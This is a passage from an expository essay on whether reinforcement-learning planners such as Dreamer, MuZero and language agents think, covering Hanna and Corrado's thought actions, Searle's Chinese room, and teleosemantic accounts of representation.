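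Newer systems have narrowed some of these gaps. RP1 makes each decision with nine rollouts, and Gumbel MuZero can learn 9×9 Go with two simulations per move. A single Qwen-AgentWorld model can simulate terminals, browsers and phones. But it is easier to get a good decision from a few simulations when they are accurate, whereas Hamrick was describing people's ability to manage with a few simulations that may be badly wrong.

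She also considers it an open question how people control their simulations during deliberation. Some researchers treat deciding how much to plan as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. MuZero's designers fixed the amount of search in advance, so it searches as long when the move is obvious as when it is difficult.

### Thinking as an action

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study agents that decide for themselves when to think. They define a thought Markov decision process, which adds a set of thought states, T, and a set of thought actions, C, to the ordinary Markov decision process. At each step, the agent's policy takes in the environment's state s and the agent's thought state τ, and selects either an ordinary action from A or a thought action from C.

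| | Environment state s | Thought state τ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | May change | Stays the same | r(s, a) |
| Thought action | Stays the same | May change | 0 |

In a reasoning language model, for example, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, which does not count towards the model's score, and the ordinary actions are the words of the answer. Each thought takes one time step, so it delays all later rewards and multiplies their value by γ.

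Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose that an optimal policy did think in state s. Since thoughts earn nothing, it would have to stop after some number of them, k, and act from a new thought state τ′. Its value at the start would be

v(s, τ) = γᵏ v(s, τ′).

If the policy behaved in τ as it already does in τ′, it would collect the same rewards k steps sooner and so have a higher value, which contradicts the assumption that it was optimal. The proof requires that rewards are never negative and that a positive reward is always reachable. With negative rewards, an agent might think only to postpone a penalty.

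An imperfect policy can still benefit from thinking. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised form of learning that repeatedly calculates the value of the current policy and then switches to the best available action in every state. If the current policy acts in thought state τ, learning replaces that action with a thought leading to τ′ only when

γv(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a.

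Here q is the value of taking action a now and then following the current policy. So the agent must already behave better in τ′ than in τ, by enough to make up for the delay.

The corridor from the first section illustrates this, with γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent has an "impatient" thought state in which it always goes left and a "patient" one in which it always goes right. It starts in cell 1, feeling neither impatience nor patience, since these are only labels for two settings of the policy. In the impatient state, its options are:

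- Go left: 5.
- Go right: 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, because the impatient policy turns back in cell 2 and leaves by the side door.
- Switch to the patient state: 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

Learning selects the thought. The next table shows what the agent does in the impatient state after each round of policy iteration.

| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | Left | Left |
| 1 | Think | Think | Right |
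| 2 | Think (tied with right) | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right |

Thinking disappears first near the far door and last in cell 1, as the impatient policy learns to go right without it. Hanna and Corrado show the same pattern in a row of ten states. They also suggest that thinking may remain useful to an agent that lacks the capacity to store a good policy for every task.

The inequality also determines when the agent should stop thinking. Another thought is worthwhile only if the agent gains more from better behaviour than it loses from the delay. Monte Carlo tree search has no such natural stopping point, and Hanna and Corrado note that the usual practice is to search for as long as the application allows.

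To check whether language models could benefit from thought actions, researchers gave 11 models sums of five four-digit numbers. The models got between 0% and 7.2% right when they had to answer directly, and between 28.5% and 96.1% right when the prompt also worked through the partial sums, leaving only one addition. Because the researchers wrote the partial sums themselves, the test shows that these models do better when they start from a good thought state, but not that they would reach one unaided.

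In another experiment, Hanna and Corrado trained a transformer to imitate an agent that walked to one of two opposite corners of a small grid. That agent output "A" when heading for one corner and "B" for the other, though the letters had no effect on the grid. They then used model-free reinforcement learning to train the transformer to visit both corners in order. It learned much faster when it could use the letters. A trained agent output "A", walked to the first corner, output "B" and walked to the second. Agents that skipped the imitation training never learned the task.

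The transformer eventually learned the task without letters too, because some of its moves had a similar effect. For example, it tended to keep going to the bottom corner after two or three steps down. So an action in the world can also serve as a cue for the agent's own policy.

The letters "A" and "B" are not predictions of anything. Thinking in Hanna and Corrado's sense requires neither a world model nor an imagined future, which distinguishes their account from those of Craik, Dennett, Hesslow and Butlin.

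A thought action also differs from the planning that Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban agent, which is a computation inside the policy that the agent cannot choose to prolong. A thought action is an output of the policy, so the agent can learn when to think just as it learns when to move. MuZero also cannot choose when to search, because its program starts and stops the search. Thinker, an agent from 2023, falls in between. Its policy chooses which actions to try in planning, but it always plans for a fixed number of steps before each real step, so it learns how to think but not when.

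### Five systems compared

These accounts suggest four conditions to look for in an agent: it represents something absent, such as a possible future; it chooses an action because of that representation; it controls when the process starts and stops; and it can apply the process to new problems.

*Dyna-Think* (2025) trained language agents with 32 billion parameters to simulate the results of actions as part of their reasoning while operating a computer. With several attempts per task, the agents performed about as well as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and wrote about half as much text. The table compares this kind of agent with four cases from earlier sections.

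| System | Represents what is absent | Chooses because of it | Controls when to start and stop | Applies it to new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-racing controller | Partly: its input contains information about the next frame | Yes, but memory may matter more than prediction | No | New tracks in the same game |
| Dreamer in training | Yes: short imagined rollouts | Later: the rollouts change the policy | No: the training program does | Mainly situations like those in its data |
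| Dreamer in action | Partly: a memory of the past, but no rollouts | Yes, because of the memory | No | Only as far as its policy generalises |
| MuZero | Yes, where it affects rewards, values or policies | Yes: the search selects the move | No: the number of simulations is fixed | Poorly when the reward changes |
| Simulating language agent | Yes: predictions in its reasoning | Probably, but this needs testing | Yes: through the text it writes | Many kinds of task, with frequent errors |

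Whether an agent counts as thinking depends on which of these conditions an account requires. Craik, Dennett and Hesslow wrote before any of the five systems existed, so the next table applies their conditions to the systems and does not report their opinions of them.

| Condition | Car-racing controller | Dreamer in training | Dreamer in action | MuZero | Simulating language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
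| Tries out actions in a model (Craik, Dennett, Buckner) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulates with the mechanisms it uses to act and perceive (Hesslow) | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Searches forward to choose its action (Butlin) | No | No | No | Yes | If its predictions guide the choice |
| Has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons (Dung) | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Chooses thought actions that improve its behaviour (Hanna and Corrado) | No | No | No | No | Yes, if they help |

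The car-racing controller meets none of these conditions. Like the tide predictor, it passes only Craik's weaker test of making predictions with a model whose structure is similar to that of the thing it models. In Dennett's terms, its design is Darwinian, because an evolution strategy generated controllers and tested them in the real game.

During training, Dreamer resembles a Popperian creature, because bad actions can fail in imagination before the agent tries them in the environment. The trained policy then acts from what it has learned without imagining the results first, much as a practised athlete may throw a ball without first imagining the throw. On Butlin's argument, even the training does not count as forward search, because the agent is not using those rollouts to select its current action.

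MuZero tries out actions and chooses one based on the results, but it does not decide whether to search. If thinking required that decision, MuZero's search would not count, and neither would some human mental simulation. Hamrick counts the motor system's predictions as mental simulation, and people do not normally decide to start these predictions, which have to arrive within a tenth of a second to guide movement. Control over when to think therefore seems more like a mark of deliberation than a requirement for all thinking.

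The simulating language agent meets the most conditions, but only if its written predictions guide its choice. Even if the agent acts differently without them, it may not be using them as predictions. In Hanna and Corrado's grid, the letter "A" changed what the agent did without describing any future, and a sentence about the future could work the same way. To show that the agent uses the sentence as a prediction, researchers would have to change the outcome it describes and find that the agent's choice changes to suit the new outcome.

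## Could a rollout be a mere simulation of thinking?

Proof that an agent's predictions guide its choices would not have convinced the philosopher John Searle that the agent was thinking. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't drench anyone and a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

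### The Chinese room

The rainstorm is an illustration, and Searle's main argument is a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching signs by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules and passes out more signs, which happen to be good answers. Eventually nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand it either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

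The argument has four steps:

1. A program works on symbols according to their form alone.
2. A person could follow any such program without learning what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is not enough to give the symbols a meaning.
4. Thinking requires states that mean something, so running a program is not enough for thinking.

Searle accepted that machines can think. He considered brains to be machines, and he allowed that an artificial machine could also think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends his argument, stresses this point and warns against confusing what a mind is with how anyone could detect one.

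The program Searle discussed answered questions about stories, whereas many planning agents receive camera images and move motors. The corridor agent from the first section can illustrate Searle's response to this "robot reply". A camera sends Searle, who is inside the robot, a sign that stands for cell 1, though he doesn't know this. His rulebook contains the six-row table, with signs that mean nothing to him for the cells and actions. He does the arithmetic, finds that 8.1 is more than 5, and passes out a sign that makes the robot go right. He has carried out both imagined rollouts without knowing there is a corridor.

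Other critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer works less well for a robot. If he memorises the corridor table, the camera and motors that connect the signs to a corridor are still outside him. Searle thought such connections add nothing to understanding, but the thought experiment shows only what the man understands, not what the robot understands.

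### Simulating a world or simulating a thinker

A different weakness of the rainstorm comparison is that a rollout simulates the environment, not the agent's thinking. The fireballs in a VizDoom rollout are simulated. But if the agent thinks at all, it does so by using imagined events to choose or learn a real action, and that use is not simulated. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor contained no seawater, but ship's captains could rely on its predictions. Likewise, V-JEPA 2-AC searches over imagined gripper movements to choose the ones that make a real gripper close around a cup.

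Unlike the story program, which was meant to simulate how people understand stories, Dreamer and MuZero learn to earn reward, and their training does not favour any resemblance to human deliberation. Some rollouts do include another agent, as when MuZero searches ahead in Go and every second imagined move is the opponent's. Searle's rainstorm comparison applies to those moves as he intended, because predicting an opponent's move correctly does not put the opponent's thoughts into the search tree.

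A simulation can be a real instance of what it simulates. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, compare a simulated hurricane with a simulated calculator. The simulated hurricane has no wind or water, so it is not a hurricane. The simulated calculator still turns 2 + 2 into 4, so it is a calculator. They are writing about consciousness, and conclude that Searle's comparison assumes an answer to the question instead of providing one. The same reasoning applies to planning. If planning just means comparing predicted outcomes and acting on the comparison, a program that does this is planning.

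Searle had already argued that a computer doing arithmetic prints "4" without any idea that "4" means 4, and that only people treat the mark as a number. He could say the same of MuZero, whose program turns some numbers into others that people interpret as moves and rewards. He wrote that any meaning a computer's states appear to have exists only for its programmers and users. To answer him, one has to show that a state inside an agent can be about something without anyone to interpret it. The distinction between simulating a world and simulating a thinker does not show this.

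### Can a latent state be about the world?

MuZero's training does not require its latent state to match the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues mean this when they write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero is a difficult case because this wording makes its designers seem to agree with Searle, but the latent state may still come to carry information about the game.

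*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined latent states of four numbers in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Situations that were close together in the real dynamics were also close together in the latent space, although the model had learned only from a reward signal. But in this task, such situations also have similar values, so the model may have learned to organize them by value rather than by the car's dynamics.

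Carrying information is not enough for meaning. Smoke carries information about fire, but it is not about fire in the way that a thought is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses three criteria for representation, which in simple terms are:

- **Information:** the state varies with the thing it represents.
- **Use:** the system relies on the state to produce its behaviour.
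- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong.

Researchers can test whether a system uses a state by altering the state and seeing how the output changes, a method that *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. The model-free Sokoban agent met the first two criteria, since its memory contained its future route and altering that memory changed the route. For MuZero, Guei and colleagues' decoder shows only that the latent states carry information about the stones on the board. To show that MuZero uses that information, researchers would have to alter the encoded position of a stone and find that MuZero's move changes accordingly.

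A family of theories called teleosemantics also considers a state's history. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function through natural selection or learning. Butlin explains the philosopher Fred Dretske's version with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state, R, when a red pellet is in view. Pecking then brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in state R. For Dretske, R now represents red pellets, because its correlation with them is part of the reason the bird came to act on it.

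Trained networks seem to fit this account. Butlin points out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets Dretske's conditions. Training preserves the link between an internal "panda" pattern and the output "panda" because that pattern occurs when the image shows a panda. MuZero's states could get their content in a similar way, without anyone having to interpret them. Training strengthens the link from a latent state to a prediction of reward because the reward did follow, and the search then uses the prediction. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also argues that AI systems have content, and draws on teleosemantics to explain how.

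### Difficulties with content from function

According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these theories is that functions are too indeterminate to give a state one definite content. In the bird's training, every red pellet was both food and a small red object. Pecking at a red bead later is a mistake if R means "food", but not if R means "small red object". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a closely related problem, Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If beads can also cause R, then perhaps R means "pellet or bead", and the bird can never be wrong about either.

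The problem is worse for MuZero because its training ignores differences that never affect rewards, values or policies. In the corridor, a latent state might mean "cell 1" or only "a place where going right is worth 8.1". The search narrows down the meaning, because the same state must also lead to a prediction of 5 for going left. But nothing in the training would tie the state to the colour of a lamp that has no effect on the rewards.

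Teleosemantics also makes the content of present thoughts depend on the past, which *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (Godfrey-Smith 1998) identifies as a source of controversy. The usual example is Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. It has no history of selection or learning, so its states would not represent anything. Similarly, a file of random numbers that happened to match MuZero's trained weights would play the same moves as MuZero, but its states would have no content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a response by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but relaxes the requirement for an evolutionary history. On this view, the random file might gain content later by interacting with the game.

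*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises an objection closer to Searle's. It argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has in a system that already uses content, but not how a physical system comes to use content. Searle could argue that MuZero's search just applies more rules to more symbols, so calling this "use" assumes the point in dispute. A defender can reply that the search leads to actions, which succeed or fail regardless of how anyone interprets them.

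### When is a prediction false?

The third criterion, misrepresentation, tests whether a prediction can be false rather than merely useless, like a blunt knife. To be false, a prediction must be about something definite, the agent must rely on it as a guide to that thing, and there must be a standard of correctness other than whether the agent does well. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of a piece of rope that triggers someone's mental representation of a snake. If that person jumps back, they have used the representation, and it is wrong because no snake is there.

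MuZero's reward predictions pass this test. In their study of MuZero, He and colleagues define the error for a sequence of h actions as

|Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ|, summing from k = 0 to h − 1,

where rₖ is the reward that the environment gives at step k and r̂ₖ is the reward that the model predicts. If someone has locked the far door in the corridor, the model still predicts 8.1 for going right three times. The real return is 0, so the error is 8.1. The corridor determines the real return whether or not anyone is watching. But an ordinary MuZero's training never compares its latent states with the environment in this way. Its predictions may therefore be about future rewards even if none of its latent states is about a door.

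Whether a prediction is true also doesn't determine whether it is useful. A model that always predicts a green lamp in the corridor is often wrong but still good for planning, because predicting the lamp's colour perfectly would not help the agent.

Most imagined rollouts predict events that never happen, because the agent takes only one of the actions it considered. Such a prediction is true or false depending on what the environment would have done. Researchers can check this in a computer game by restoring the same state and taking the imagined action, but with a real robot they can only recreate the situation approximately.

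*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* holds that any good theory of content must allow for error, not that the possibility of error gives a state its content. MuZero's false predictions therefore do not prove that its states mean anything. Searle could add that a faulty thermostat also misreads the temperature, and he took it as a basic fact that thermostats have no beliefs.

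### Concepts and the criticism of Buckner

A thermostat cannot combine what it registers with anything else, while a person who understands "cube", "sphere" and "behind" can imagine a cube behind a sphere or a sphere behind a cube. Buckner argues that neural networks are beginning to explain this kind of imagination. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary from a 2024 roundtable on his book, makes two main objections.

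The first objection is that image generators solve the wrong problem. Fodor asked how the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food in someone who has often experienced them together. A generator that turns the general idea of a bell into a picture of one does not explain this. The second objection is that the networks are bad at combining ideas. In one study, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was right more than 92% of the time on single objects such as "red cube". It was right 31.4% of the time on new combinations of two objects and never right on new relations such as "cube behind cylinder". In another study, people judged that only 22.2% of DALL-E 2's images matched prompts describing relations. In a 2024 test, models including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision answered questions about images divided into panels. The best model averaged about 72%, while people made no mistakes.

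These tests all date from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of what newer models can do. The first objection doesn't apply to world models in the same way. A dynamics network stores the effects of past experience in its weights and uses them to predict what comes next, which is much closer to what Fodor asked for. According to the commentary, Fodor described a neural-network solution to his problem.

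Buckner does not appear to have published a reply. He had already acknowledged in his book that some earlier networks lacked the "glue" to combine features in truly new ways, and according to the commentary, the newer ones still do. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in *Review of Cameron J. Buckner’s From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, object more generally that Buckner's proposed architecture is not precise enough to yield testable predictions.

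The ability to combine concepts freely may also be too strict a requirement for all thinking. Searle himself found it natural to attribute mental states to dogs, partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise. It would be odd to withdraw that judgement because a dog could not tell "cube behind sphere" from "sphere behind cube".

### Thinking without consciousness

An agent might think without being conscious. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan argues that creativity, at least, does not generally require consciousness. He cites songwriters such as Paul Simon, who said he consciously tried not to think about what a song should say. Langland-Hassan also discusses the philosopher Bence Nanay's definition of mental imagery as perceptual processing without a corresponding sensory stimulus. Dreamer comes close to meeting this definition when its memory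 network runs on predicted latent states instead of encoded images. The definition does not include experience, so Dreamer could have imagery in this sense without feeling anything.

Other views tie thinking to consciousness. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Searle holds in a later book that all mental phenomena are either conscious or potentially conscious. If he is right, a planner that could never be conscious does not think, however well it uses its rollouts.

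The dispute about machine consciousness also depends on what a simulation preserves. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that the slogan "a simulation is not the real thing" conflates two claims. It is true that a simulation is made of different material, but the claim that it lacks the structure that matters for consciousness needs a separate argument.

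Chandaria and colleagues calculated illustrative probabilities that current language models have the capacity for consciousness. The results ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as a measurement. Evidence that rollouts guide an agent's choices would do little to settle the question for someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue.

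### What each argument would establish

| Argument | What it would establish if sound | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm comparison | Simulating a process does not always produce it | Whether planning is more like a hurricane or a calculator |
| Chinese room | No agent thinks merely because it runs a program | Whether its body, history or hardware could supply what is missing |
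| A rollout simulates the environment | Unreal events in a rollout are no evidence against thinking | Whether the rollout means anything to the agent |
| Content from function | An agent's predictions can be true or false without an interpreter | Whether the agent has beliefs or understands them |
| Criticism of Buckner | The networks he discusses do not explain human imagination | Whether other networks do, and whether simpler thinking needs concepts |
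| Searle's later view of the mind | Nothing thinks unless it is at least potentially conscious | Which machines, if any, could be conscious |

The Chinese room argument and the function-based account of content conflict less than they seem. If learning and successful action can give a state its content, a program in a trained robot can have meaning that the same program lacks in a locked room. Searle could accept this and still argue that the program alone is not enough for meaning, because the meaning would come from the robot's history and connections to the world.
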